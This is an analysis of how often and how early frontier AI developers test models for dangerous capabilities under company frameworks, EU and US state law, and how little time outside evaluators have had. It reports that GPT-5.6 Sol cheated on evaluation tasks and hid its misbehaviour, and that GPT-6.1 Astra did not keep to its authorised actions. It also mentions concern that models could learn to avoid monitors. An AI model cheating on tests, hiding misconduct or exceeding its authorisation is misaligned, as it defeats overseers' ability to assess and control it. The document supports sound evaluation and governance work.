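A hypothetical example shows how much the rules can differ. A developer finishes a comprehensive assessment of its current model in month 0 and keeps improving it. In month 3, a round of reinforcement learning makes the model noticeably better at cyberattacks but uses little compute. In month 5, the developer finishes pretraining a successor with three times the effective compute of the assessed model, then gives it the same reinforcement learning. It releases the successor to the public in month 8. No earlier version has been on sale.

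| Rule | What sets it off | Start of a full assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Six months of accumulated improvements; threefold growth is below the fourfold limit | Month 6 |
| Naver | The quarterly schedule; threefold growth is below the sixfold limit | Months 3 and 6 |
| Microsoft | A quick check during pretraining, say in month 4, another at its end in month 5, and another before release | Month 4 or 5 if a check shows frontier capabilities, otherwise later or never |
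| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The first external deployment | Before month 8, on a date the company chooses |

Suppose again that testing takes one month and building safeguards takes three. To keep the release date, the developer has to start the decisive assessment by month 4. Under Anthropic's rule it starts in month 6, and a bad result would delay the release to month 10. Naver's first test is early enough, but it can't examine the successor because that model isn't finished yet. Naver's second test also comes in month 6.

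Microsoft's rule can meet the deadline if the month 4 check catches the problem. But that check could easily miss it, because the cyber ability came from reinforcement learning, which the unfinished model hasn't had yet. The developer would then have to hope that the model tested in month 5 had some post-training.

Google DeepMind's rule requires an assessment before release but doesn't specify how long before, so a careful team could begin in month 4 and a hurried one in month 7. The company's alert thresholds would help only if somebody ran the tests early enough.

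Small changes to this history would change when the assessments happen. If Anthropic's automated tests measured a further 1.4-fold gain from the reinforcement learning, the successor would be at 4.2 times the old model and its assessment would begin in month 5. If the upgrade in month 3 arrived a day after Naver's quarterly test, three months would pass before the next one.

None of the four rules sets the start of an assessment by counting back from the planned release date to allow time for testing and safeguards. A developer could fully comply with any of them and still have to choose in month 7 between delaying the release and releasing the model without the protection it promised.

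### What the companies changed

Early policies set more numerical thresholds than later ones. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Its compute threshold was lower than Anthropic's fourfold increase or Google DeepMind's original sixfold increase.

OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, replaced the doubling rule with the "plausible chance" test. OpenAI pointed at the time to upgrades made without a major training run. A compute trigger does miss these, but that is only a reason to add another trigger alongside it. A model with twice the effective compute is still worth testing, whatever else has improved.

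*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists Google DeepMind's switch from testing at a set interval to "regular" testing among the changes that lowered the company's grade. It also criticizes companies more generally for revising their policies without a change log or stated reasons, because outsiders then can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its promise. Under the Tracked Capability Levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026, reaching a level also calls for an assessment.

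Anthropic gave fuller explanations when it lengthened its testing interval in 2024 and when it published version 3 of its policy in February 2026. However, the grading study mentions the 2026 explanations in connection with Anthropic ending its promise to pause unilaterally.

Since version 3, the policy has relied mostly on reports. Unlike a testing trigger, a reporting deadline sets when the work must end. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic published a Risk Report in month 0 of the invented history, the next would be due by month 6, so the tests behind it would have to begin some weeks earlier. This is a small improvement over version 2.2. But the 30-day deadline for reporting on a riskier model in internal use starts only after Anthropic has found the greater risk, either by testing the model or by noticing something in use.

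The protections for internal deployment that OpenAI described in November 2026 extend the 2025 framework's attention to agents that only staff use.

Some of these changes don't show up in a count of policies. The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed nine companies with rules on evaluation frequency. The December edition also listed nine, but Meta had replaced xAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were on both lists, though by December neither company's policy gave a fixed interval for comprehensive assessments.

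### How the grading study scored the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is an attempt to measure such differences. A team at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, derived 65 weighted criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored twelve companies' policies on each criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the best possible treatment. One researcher first scored most of the criteria, another covered governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

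To get full marks for evaluation frequency, a policy must commit the company to repeating its tests at regular intervals and after a set increase in effective compute. It must also require maximal elicitation and give a reason for the chosen frequency.

| Company | Score for evaluation frequency |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 100% |
| Naver | 90% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| G42, Magic | 50% |
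| Google DeepMind | 10% |
| OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere | 0% |

Companies get credit on this criterion for testing on a regular schedule and little credit for tests tied to a stage of development, so a company that tests its models can still score 0%. OpenAI got 0% because its framework doesn't tie testing to growth in effective compute, although the framework covers every frontier release and scored 90% for its approach to elicitation. Amazon also got 0%, although it promises tests during training and before deployment.

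The scoring also rewards having a schedule more than the schedule's quality, a limitation the authors admit for the whole study. Naver tests twice as often as Anthropic did but got a lower score. Anthropic scored 100% for a rule that, in the invented history above, starts the assessment two months late. The scores help identify policies without a fixed schedule, but they can't show whether a schedule leaves enough time for safeguards.

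The grades are based only on the written policies, so a company gets no credit for testing more than it promises and loses nothing for ignoring its promises. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which the study discloses. Frequency makes up only 1.25% of the overall grade, so a company could go from no schedule to a perfect one and barely change its position.

The study's most useful point for scheduling is that Google DeepMind should not wait to test until somebody notices a jump in capabilities, because the jump may by then be too large for the safeguards. It favors frequent tests at a steady pace.

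Google DeepMind runs automated benchmarks after training runs, which partly addresses the risk that a capability gain goes unnoticed. Anthropic's fourfold rule also depended on automated tests, so it too required somebody to notice a gain. But Anthropic had the six-month limit, which would eventually have required a comprehensive assessment even if the benchmarks missed a jump, while Google DeepMind's version 3.0 set no latest date for an assessment between releases.

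Testing at regular intervals limits how long a jump in a model's capabilities can go unnoticed, although a jump can still happen the day after a test. A developer needs that limit to calculate a safety buffer. Without a maximum interval, the k in the earlier condition could be any number.

### The case for flexible triggers

Developers have good reasons to avoid fixed numbers. Nobody knows the right interval, and a number chosen in 2023 reflects how companies built models then. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative capability thresholds, saying they allow flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. The grading study acknowledges that discretion may be pragmatic under technical uncertainty, and that some revisions may correct badly calibrated commitments.

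Fixed rules can also misdirect effort. A quarterly deadline applies equally to a model that has hardly changed and to one that has just gained the ability to find software flaws. A company with a limited number of specialists may improve safety more by assessing the second model at length than by assessing both briefly. Anthropic says that quarterly deadlines crowded out thorough tests, which supports this, although Anthropic had to meet those deadlines itself.

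Developers can also game a numerical threshold. If a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers an assessment, a team has a reason to stop at 3.9 times, or to choose the measure of effective compute that gives the lower figure. Under a rule based on judgement, someone can at least object that the model is obviously more capable.

These arguments are strong against a policy that relies on one number alone, but weaker against one that sets a maximum interval and allows earlier tests, as Anthropic's version 2.2 did. Under that version, the company could use its discretion only to bring an assessment forward. Under a rule that depends entirely on judgement, the people who decide when to test can also delay an assessment, and they are most likely to want to when a competitor is about to release something.

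The developers' remaining concern is legal. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its published framework, so committing to a six-month deadline, which the company might miss, is riskier than vaguely promising to test regularly. The study accepts that detailed commitments may create liability and treats this as part of the accountability the policies are supposed to provide. The risk is also a reason to choose an interval that the company's testers can keep. A six-month limit that a company can meet is better than a three-month limit that it meets by rushing the tests, provided that the safety buffer is wide enough for six months of growth.

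## Timing rules in law and public commitments

A company can change the triggers in its own policy, and several have done so. Laws are harder to change, but they mostly set deadlines for documents rather than tests. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a timetable for testing. It requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and further assessments afterwards, but the developer still chooses when to start. California and New York set deadlines for reporting on tests and leave the timing of the tests to each company's policy.

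### Notifying the European Commission

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the European market. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training compute. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met".

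Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the compute before a large training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before the developer finishes it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer has to keep tracking the model's compute, including any added after release.

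The threshold is based on raw compute, so better algorithms don't make notification due earlier. The Commission can, however, designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most capable, using evidence such as forecast benchmark scores, but the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because someone still has to assess the risk they are meant to reduce.

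A notification doesn't trigger an evaluation. *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, contains the separate duty to evaluate the model and sets no date or interval for doing so. The Commission's guidelines add that assessment should run continuously from the start of the large pretraining run, with more thorough work "at regular intervals and before key decisions", but they don't define a regular interval. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

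### Testing under the Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can follow it or show that they comply with the Act by other adequate means. The Commission has enforced the duties for new models, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

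Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the chapter in full. Each signatory writes a risk management framework, much like the company policies in the previous section. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

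A company has to name and justify the trigger points for lighter-touch evaluations in its framework. It can tie these points to elapsed time, training compute, a stage of development, wider access for users, more computation per answer or new tools. The Code sets no maximum interval, so a company could choose a few widely spaced points if it can defend them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Evaluation results, serious incidents and findings from monitoring a released model can all lead to deeper tests or a full assessment.

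The developer must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market. In this assessment, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It doesn't have to repeat earlier work that still applies to the model's risks, so tests on a late checkpoint may count if little has changed since.

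The Code also requires the developer to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for safeguards that fail, as well as the later gains and missed abilities in the buffer calculation above, but the Code doesn't set its size.

After release, a company must do a new full assessment whenever something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. More post-training, new tools, a serious incident or better test methods can do this. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the change on the market. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". The company compares the changed model with the justification in its latest report, so a series of small updates should eventually trigger a new assessment.

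A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if the signatory will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed. A developer that relies on this schedule alone needs the wider buffer calculated earlier for Anthropic's six-month interval.

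The Code suggests that both internal and external evaluators should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company can allow less time if it can show that a particular test needs less.

Signatories normally have to use outside evaluators too. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than a safe reference model, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. A company that needs a search of that length and then gives the evaluators another 20 has to begin eight weeks before release, not counting time for contracts or for fixing what the evaluators find.

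The company must submit its assessment report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the report up to 15 business days later, but it must quickly provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The extension doesn't allow the company to postpone the assessment itself.

### State laws and voluntary commitments

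California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. This threshold is ten times the EU's and includes compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties relevant to testing apply only to large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

*California SB 53* (2025, enacted text from AGORA) requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The law sets no start date for the assessments, but it requires the developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and to comply with that framework. If a large developer writes a voluntary promise to test every six months into its framework, the promise becomes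 a legal duty.

Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use. A limited release to vetted customers, like OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Cyber, therefore seems to count, which would make the report due before general release. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count, so a company can send it to testers months earlier without having to publish anything.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. This is also a reporting deadline, and the wording doesn't clearly require a company that made no assessment during a quarter to make one. Its framework must still explain how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

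New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reports that large developers must publish and follow a framework for developing and assessing their models. All developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report before or at the time of deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act therefore sets a deadline for the report but relies on large developers' frameworks for the tests.

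The final version of New York's RAISE Act is close to California's law. It has the same $500 million revenue test, and it sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). It also gives a new state office the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Whether the office could set testing periods depends on the scope of that power.

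Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company kept to its testing schedule, but a yearly audit can't replace a test before release, because a model may have been on sale for most of a year before the audit takes place.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. This sequence resembles the Code's, but the commitments set no fixed number of days, and no regulator enforces them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A company that tests late may violate either text without breaking the law, unless it has made the same promise in a framework that California or New York can enforce.

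### One release under the EU and California rules

Suppose a large American developer plans its first model above both compute thresholds. On 1 February 2027 it estimates that training will take 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining runs from 15 February to mid-May, staff start using the model in June, and the developer plans to release it to the public in Europe and California on 1 September. The developer has signed the EU Code and takes all the time each deadline allows. The dates below ignore public holidays.

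| Date | Due in the EU | Due in California |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notification to the Commission | A published framework that covers the model |
| 15 March | Confirmed framework | |
| 22 March | Access to the framework for the AI Office | |
| Dates the developer chooses | Lighter-touch evaluations | Any tests that its own framework promises |
| 30 June | | Summary of any assessment of internal use, then every three months |
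| 4 August | Latest start for 20 business days of evaluation | |
| 31 August | Last day to finish the full assessment | |
| 1 September | Report to the AI Office | Public report with summaries of the assessments |
| 22 September | Full report, if the developer may send it late | |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated report, based on a full assessment, unless an exception applies | |

Quarterly summaries at the end of June, September and so on are one possible schedule under SB 53. The 4 August start date comes from counting back the 20 days the Code suggests, so it isn't a fixed legal deadline either, and it leaves no time for anything to go wrong.

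If the evaluators report on 31 August that the model needs safeguards that take three months to build, the developer can't release it in Europe on time under the Code. The safeguards would be ready at the end of November. With another 20 business days for the second assessment, the release would move to the end of December.

To keep the September date, the developer would have to start its first assessment around 6 April. That leaves four weeks for testing, three months for building safeguards and four weeks for retesting. But pretraining would be only a little more than half done by then, so the testers would have to work with an unfinished checkpoint. The Code provides for an early check through its lighter-touch evaluations, but the developer decides whether to schedule one for April and how thorough to make it.

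California's law wouldn't by itself change the release date. If the company's framework requires adequate safeguards before deployment, releasing the model on 1 September would violate the framework and therefore the law. A vaguer framework might allow the release if the company publishes its summary on time.

### Testing that ends the day before release

A company could finish its tests on 31 August, publish a summary the next morning and still meet SB 53's reporting deadline. But the law requires a company that has promised a month of testing to carry it out. The company's framework must also describe how it reviews assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy, and that review is hard to do if the results arrive after managers have decided. The law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so describing two days of tests as thorough would be legally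 risky.

Even with these limits, if the framework promises only to test "before deployment", testing can end the day before release. The public report must include the model's release date but need not include the test dates, so readers may not be able to tell whether the testers had two days or two months. Requiring the report to include the start date, the end date and the version tested would add little work and let readers see when testing was rushed.

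A company can also revise a promise it finds inconvenient, but it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. On a literal reading, a developer could shorten its testing period on 10 August, release the model on 1 September and publish the change on 9 September.

The EU Code makes last-minute testing harder. The developer must decide that the risks are acceptable, and its report must describe the resources its evaluators had. If they had only three days, the AI Office should be able to find out and ask why the developer gave them fewer than the suggested 20.

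The AI Office may still find out too late, because the report can arrive on the day of release or, with the extension, three weeks afterwards. The Code requires the framework two weeks before release, but the framework describes the company's procedures and doesn't have to include the new model's test results. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to read the results before customers get the model. A later fine may deter future rushed tests, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have it.

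### The reasons for leaving periods open

The Code leaves testing time flexible mainly because the right amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. An automated benchmark may finish overnight, while a study of whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help needs participants and supervision. A single compulsory period could be far too long for the benchmark and too short for the study. The AI Act also requires the Code to keep measures proportionate to the risk, which counts against requiring a long test for every minor update.

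A fixed period would also need a clear starting point, and the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If testing had to start 60 days after a model was "finished", a company could argue that further fine-tuning had moved that date. Counting back from release avoids this argument because the release date is much easier to establish.

The drafters also chose reporting over numerical targets at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Detailed reports can reveal poor testing even without an agreed target, but only if the regulator has enough experts to read them. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter warned that the AI Office needed many more staff.

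SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety protocols before training began, and risk assessments and reasonable safeguards before release, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, a newsletter article, calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" that put those recommendations into law. In its findings, the legislature also says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

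The same Assembly analysis warns against waiting for stronger evidence of danger, because capabilities may increase suddenly. A public report gives other people evidence about a model, but one published on release day gives the developer no extra time to build safeguards.

A default testing period could still allow flexibility. The Code already sets fixed periods for notices, frameworks and reports, and its 20 business days could become the normal minimum for tests, with shorter periods allowed for stated reasons. This would prevent the most hurried assessments without treating every model alike. However, it would cover only the testing, and in the example above the safeguards took three times as long.

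## How long testing takes and how much time evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have often had less time before a release than the 20 business days the EU Code gives as an example. They have coped by building most of their tests in advance. When those tests no longer suit the model, a few more days before release help very little.

### The parts of a comprehensive assessment

Work on an evaluation can begin before anyone has written a test. Gekker and colleagues first settle which decision the results will inform. They then describe who might cause harm and how, pick out the abilities that would help that person most, and set a capability threshold for each. In their example, the attacker is a software developer who works at a critical infrastructure facility. A better test would check whether the model can help the developer move between machines inside the network without alerting standard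 security software. Testing general programming would be pointless because the developer can already program, and an insider needs little help studying the network from outside.

The table below gives durations for the later parts of the work, each from a single case. Several come from METR's log of its November 2025 work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The others come from METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems, OpenAI's assessment of Astra, and SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities.

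| Part of the work | Time in one case | What can happen before the model is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and measuring human performance | Three years for an EU programme on biological and similar threats | All of it |
| Elicitation | A comparison of scaffolds, still imperfect after METR's two weeks | Building tools and practising on older models |
| Automated runs | Two days from a bug notice to METR's draft report | Debugging on an early checkpoint |
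| Trials with human participants | No comparable figure; METR relied on a trial from early 2025 | Design and recruitment |
| Expert red-teaming | Three weeks for one person | Hiring, and practice on older systems |
| Analysis and writing | Five days from METR's draft to publication | Agreeing on the scoring rules |
| Decision | 25 days from the first warning about Astra to the verdict, with more tests in between | Agreeing on the criteria |

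Automated tests are fast because many can run in parallel. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempt 170 software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost six hours.

People then have to check the runs. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and METR's staff decided that 14 were. Counting those as failures lowered the estimated time horizon by about an hour. Staff also read failed attempts and found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks. Removing those tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Staff could read failed attempts from an earlier checkpoint, without waiting for the final version.

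Elicitation has no natural end, since a tester can always try another prompt or tool. METR tested whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would do better with OpenAI's scaffolding than with METR's. It couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks, but in a rough comparison the model did worse with OpenAI's scaffolding.

Trials with human participants are the hardest part of testing to fit in before a release. They measure whether people do better at a task with the model's help, so the group that gets help can't start until the model is available. Evaluators who are short of time rely on trials of older models. In November 2025, METR argued that OpenAI's agents wouldn't soon speed up AI research tenfold, drawing on its early 2025 study that found little or no productivity gain for experienced programmers. Using that study was sensible, but it becomes weaker evidence with every new model.

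A METR staff member spent the three weeks of red-teaming in the table attacking safeguards and found several new vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, treats safeguard testing as a separate stage. Companies first assess what a model can do, then whether their safeguards are good enough, and outsiders can help with both. Outsiders who do both need two periods of access, because the second can begin only when the safeguards exist. Three weeks of red-teaming and one week of analysis already use up the 20 business days.

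### Building tests before they are needed

METR gets most of its human completion times by paying contractors to do the tasks. Hiring more contractors speeds this up only to a point, because a 40-hour task takes each of them at least a working week. For example, having three people attempt each of twenty new 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours. Ten full-time contractors would need six weeks, if nobody gives up or finds a mistake in a task. If the next models require tasks twice as long, they would need twelve weeks.

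METR could see in November 2025 that it would soon need longer tasks. To estimate the longest time horizon its suite could measure, it invented a composite agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR's deliberately aggressive projection for OpenAI's models was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which is between those two figures. METR said at the time that it had very few tasks longer than 20 hours and was building more.

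In January 2026 METR introduced an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, which changed the results for existing models. METR (2026) reports that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A developer whose alert threshold is a time horizon of three hours would therefore have to rerun its older models on the new tasks and set a new threshold, and its lead time should include that work.

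The larger suite reached its limit within months. Only five of the 228 tasks take a skilled human 16 hours or longer, and METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. One more success raises the success rate on those five tasks by 20 percentage points.

In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. Excluding those attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was well short of automating AI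 research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

More days with GPT-5.6 Sol might have helped METR deal with the cheating, but METR would still have had too few long tasks. It had written seven months earlier that it was building them.

Other fields have the same problem. The EU has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio for three years to build and check tests of whether AI gives more people access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The consortium can adapt existing material, such as SecureBio's virology test, and plans to write new tests where there are gaps and measure how well experts do on them.

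Some tests are much faster to build. OpenAI's replacement for ExploitBench, the cyber test whose answers Astra might have seen, uses flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, so OpenAI can't have finished it before August, yet it had results by 1 September. OpenAI could work this fast because software companies publish a steady supply of newly discovered flaws, each with an obvious measure of success, and biology has no equivalent.

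The earlier date calculation therefore also has to include time to build tests. In that example, testing had to start by 1 December 2027. If the developer has no suitable test and needs six months to build one, it has to start building by 1 June 2027.

### How much time evaluators get before a release

According to Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One person testing the company's models at the time called this reckless.

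When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which didn't answer the complaint because it sets no minimum length for a test. OpenAI also disputed that it was compromising on safety, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The partner was METR, which had tested o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI released the same month. METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and with simple scaffolds, and that it expected more elicitation to give higher scores.

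The table lists the evaluation periods of outside testers since then. It also includes an earlier one from February 2025, when METR had access to GPT-4.5 for a week before release, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's post. Publication dates come from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Two other entries are METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and SecureBio's test of Astra, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

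| Model | Evaluator and period | Version and access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (report of 27 February 2025) | METR, one week before release | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini (16 April 2025) | METR, "a relatively short time" | Simple scaffolds only |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (19 November 2025) | METR, 4 to 14 November | An early checkpoint, then the final one from 7 November |
| Internal models at four companies | METR, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | The most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning |
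| GPT-5.6 Sol (26 June 2026) | METR, dates not stated in its report | The final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | SecureBio, 4 business days | Access before public release, with a reduced scope |

METR's assessment of internal models lasted 20 business days, but METR had to divide that time among four companies, and the work wasn't tied to a launch. The other assessments of known length lasted four to nine business days. SecureBio had agreed to five days with OpenAI and cut back its plans to fit, but got four. NPR quotes Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, as saying that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

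These figures fit the Financial Times report but don't prove all of it. Outside evaluators usually start after a company's own staff have been testing for some time, so SecureBio's four-day window doesn't mean that OpenAI tested for only four days. The six months for GPT-4 is also only one point of comparison, and perhaps an unusually long one. A short test can be reasonable if the model is a small step from one that testers already know well. METR treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as such a step from GPT-5 and reused much of its earlier reasoning.

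But METR relied partly on OpenAI's word that the step was small. OpenAI assured METR that the model's abilities matched the growth in effective compute, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR said it hadn't independently verified these statements. Evaluators have to rely more on such statements when they have less time to test.

### Which version evaluators see

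METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max nominally took two weeks, but for most of that time it wasn't clear which version mattered. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second would count as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

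The results in METR's report date from after the warning unless they are clearly labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. METR had some version of the model for nine business days, counting the first and last, but only three of those fell between the warning and the draft. It used the earlier days to get its tests working and to try long projects that staff have to score by hand. It made three attempts at each of two such projects with the early checkpoint and two with the later version, and all of them failed.

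GPT-4.5 is a worse case because METR tested only an earlier checkpoint. The same happened with OpenAI's o1, which METR tested before its release in December 2024.

Evaluators need more than the publicly released version of a model. SecureBio asks for one snapshot as close as possible to the planned release and another without safety filters or safety training. The first helps evaluators estimate what ordinary users could do, and the second what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. Preparing the second version is extra work that developers can easily skip when a release is close.

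Evaluators can't answer every question with access to the model alone. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and hid its misbehaviour. It was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. If a later model misbehaves less, METR wants to know whether it has improved or learned to avoid the monitors. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test, however long, can't settle this because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

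### Disclosing how long evaluators had

SecureBio's four days of access became public because of a voluntary standard called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and states in it that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Under its own version of the standard, SecureBio publishes how long it had access, which configurations of the model it tested, and whether any shortage is likely to have affected its judgement.

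In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that before a large training run begins, companies name the internal teams and outside bodies that will test the model, describe their resources, and state how many weeks or months they will have. Belfield also wants companies to share the expected start and end dates of training, so that evaluators can keep staff free. After the release, anyone could compare these plans with the testing that took place.

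The main objection is that competitors could work out release dates and change their own plans to release first. Belfield takes this seriously and suggests that companies share the most sensitive details only with governments. He expects the paperwork to be a small burden, since companies must already have this information to plan a training run.

The two kinds of disclosure are most useful together. If the agreed five days had not been disclosed, readers wouldn't know that SecureBio's four were fewer than promised. A company should also publish the date on which evaluators received the version it released, because checkpoints can change during testing, as they did for METR, and the total number of days doesn't show how long evaluators had with the final one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers report about chemical and biological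 tests, including how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. These dates would fit naturally in such a report.

Publicity alone may not give evaluators much more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down a four-day window may get no access at all, and the company can still release the model. Evaluators also need developers' permission to publish some of their findings. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

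### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI took 27 days to get from its first public warning about Astra to the start of the rollout.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | It describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new security requirements |
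| 1 September | It announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | It begins the rollout with a limited number of organisations |

The first customers got access only two days after the verdict, but work on the safeguards was already well under way. The tests between the warning and the verdict strengthened the case for a Critical rating. Testing at this level can also create new work mid-schedule. In one test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then had to report to the software's maintainers.

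The end of the schedule was still tight. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it was running a new round of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers, and that details of its safeguard tests would come in the system card at launch. It planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT users in the days after 3 September, so it would have had little time to fix a serious problem found late in that round. However, OpenAI at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, which kept the most dangerous version from customers.

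A developer can also gain testing time through a limited release. Before GPT-5.6 became generally available, OpenAI worked with expert organisations and trusted partners during a preview to find weaknesses in the safeguards. Testers in a limited release can examine a nearly finished product under realistic conditions, but this can't replace testing before the release, because some customers already have the model.

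On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

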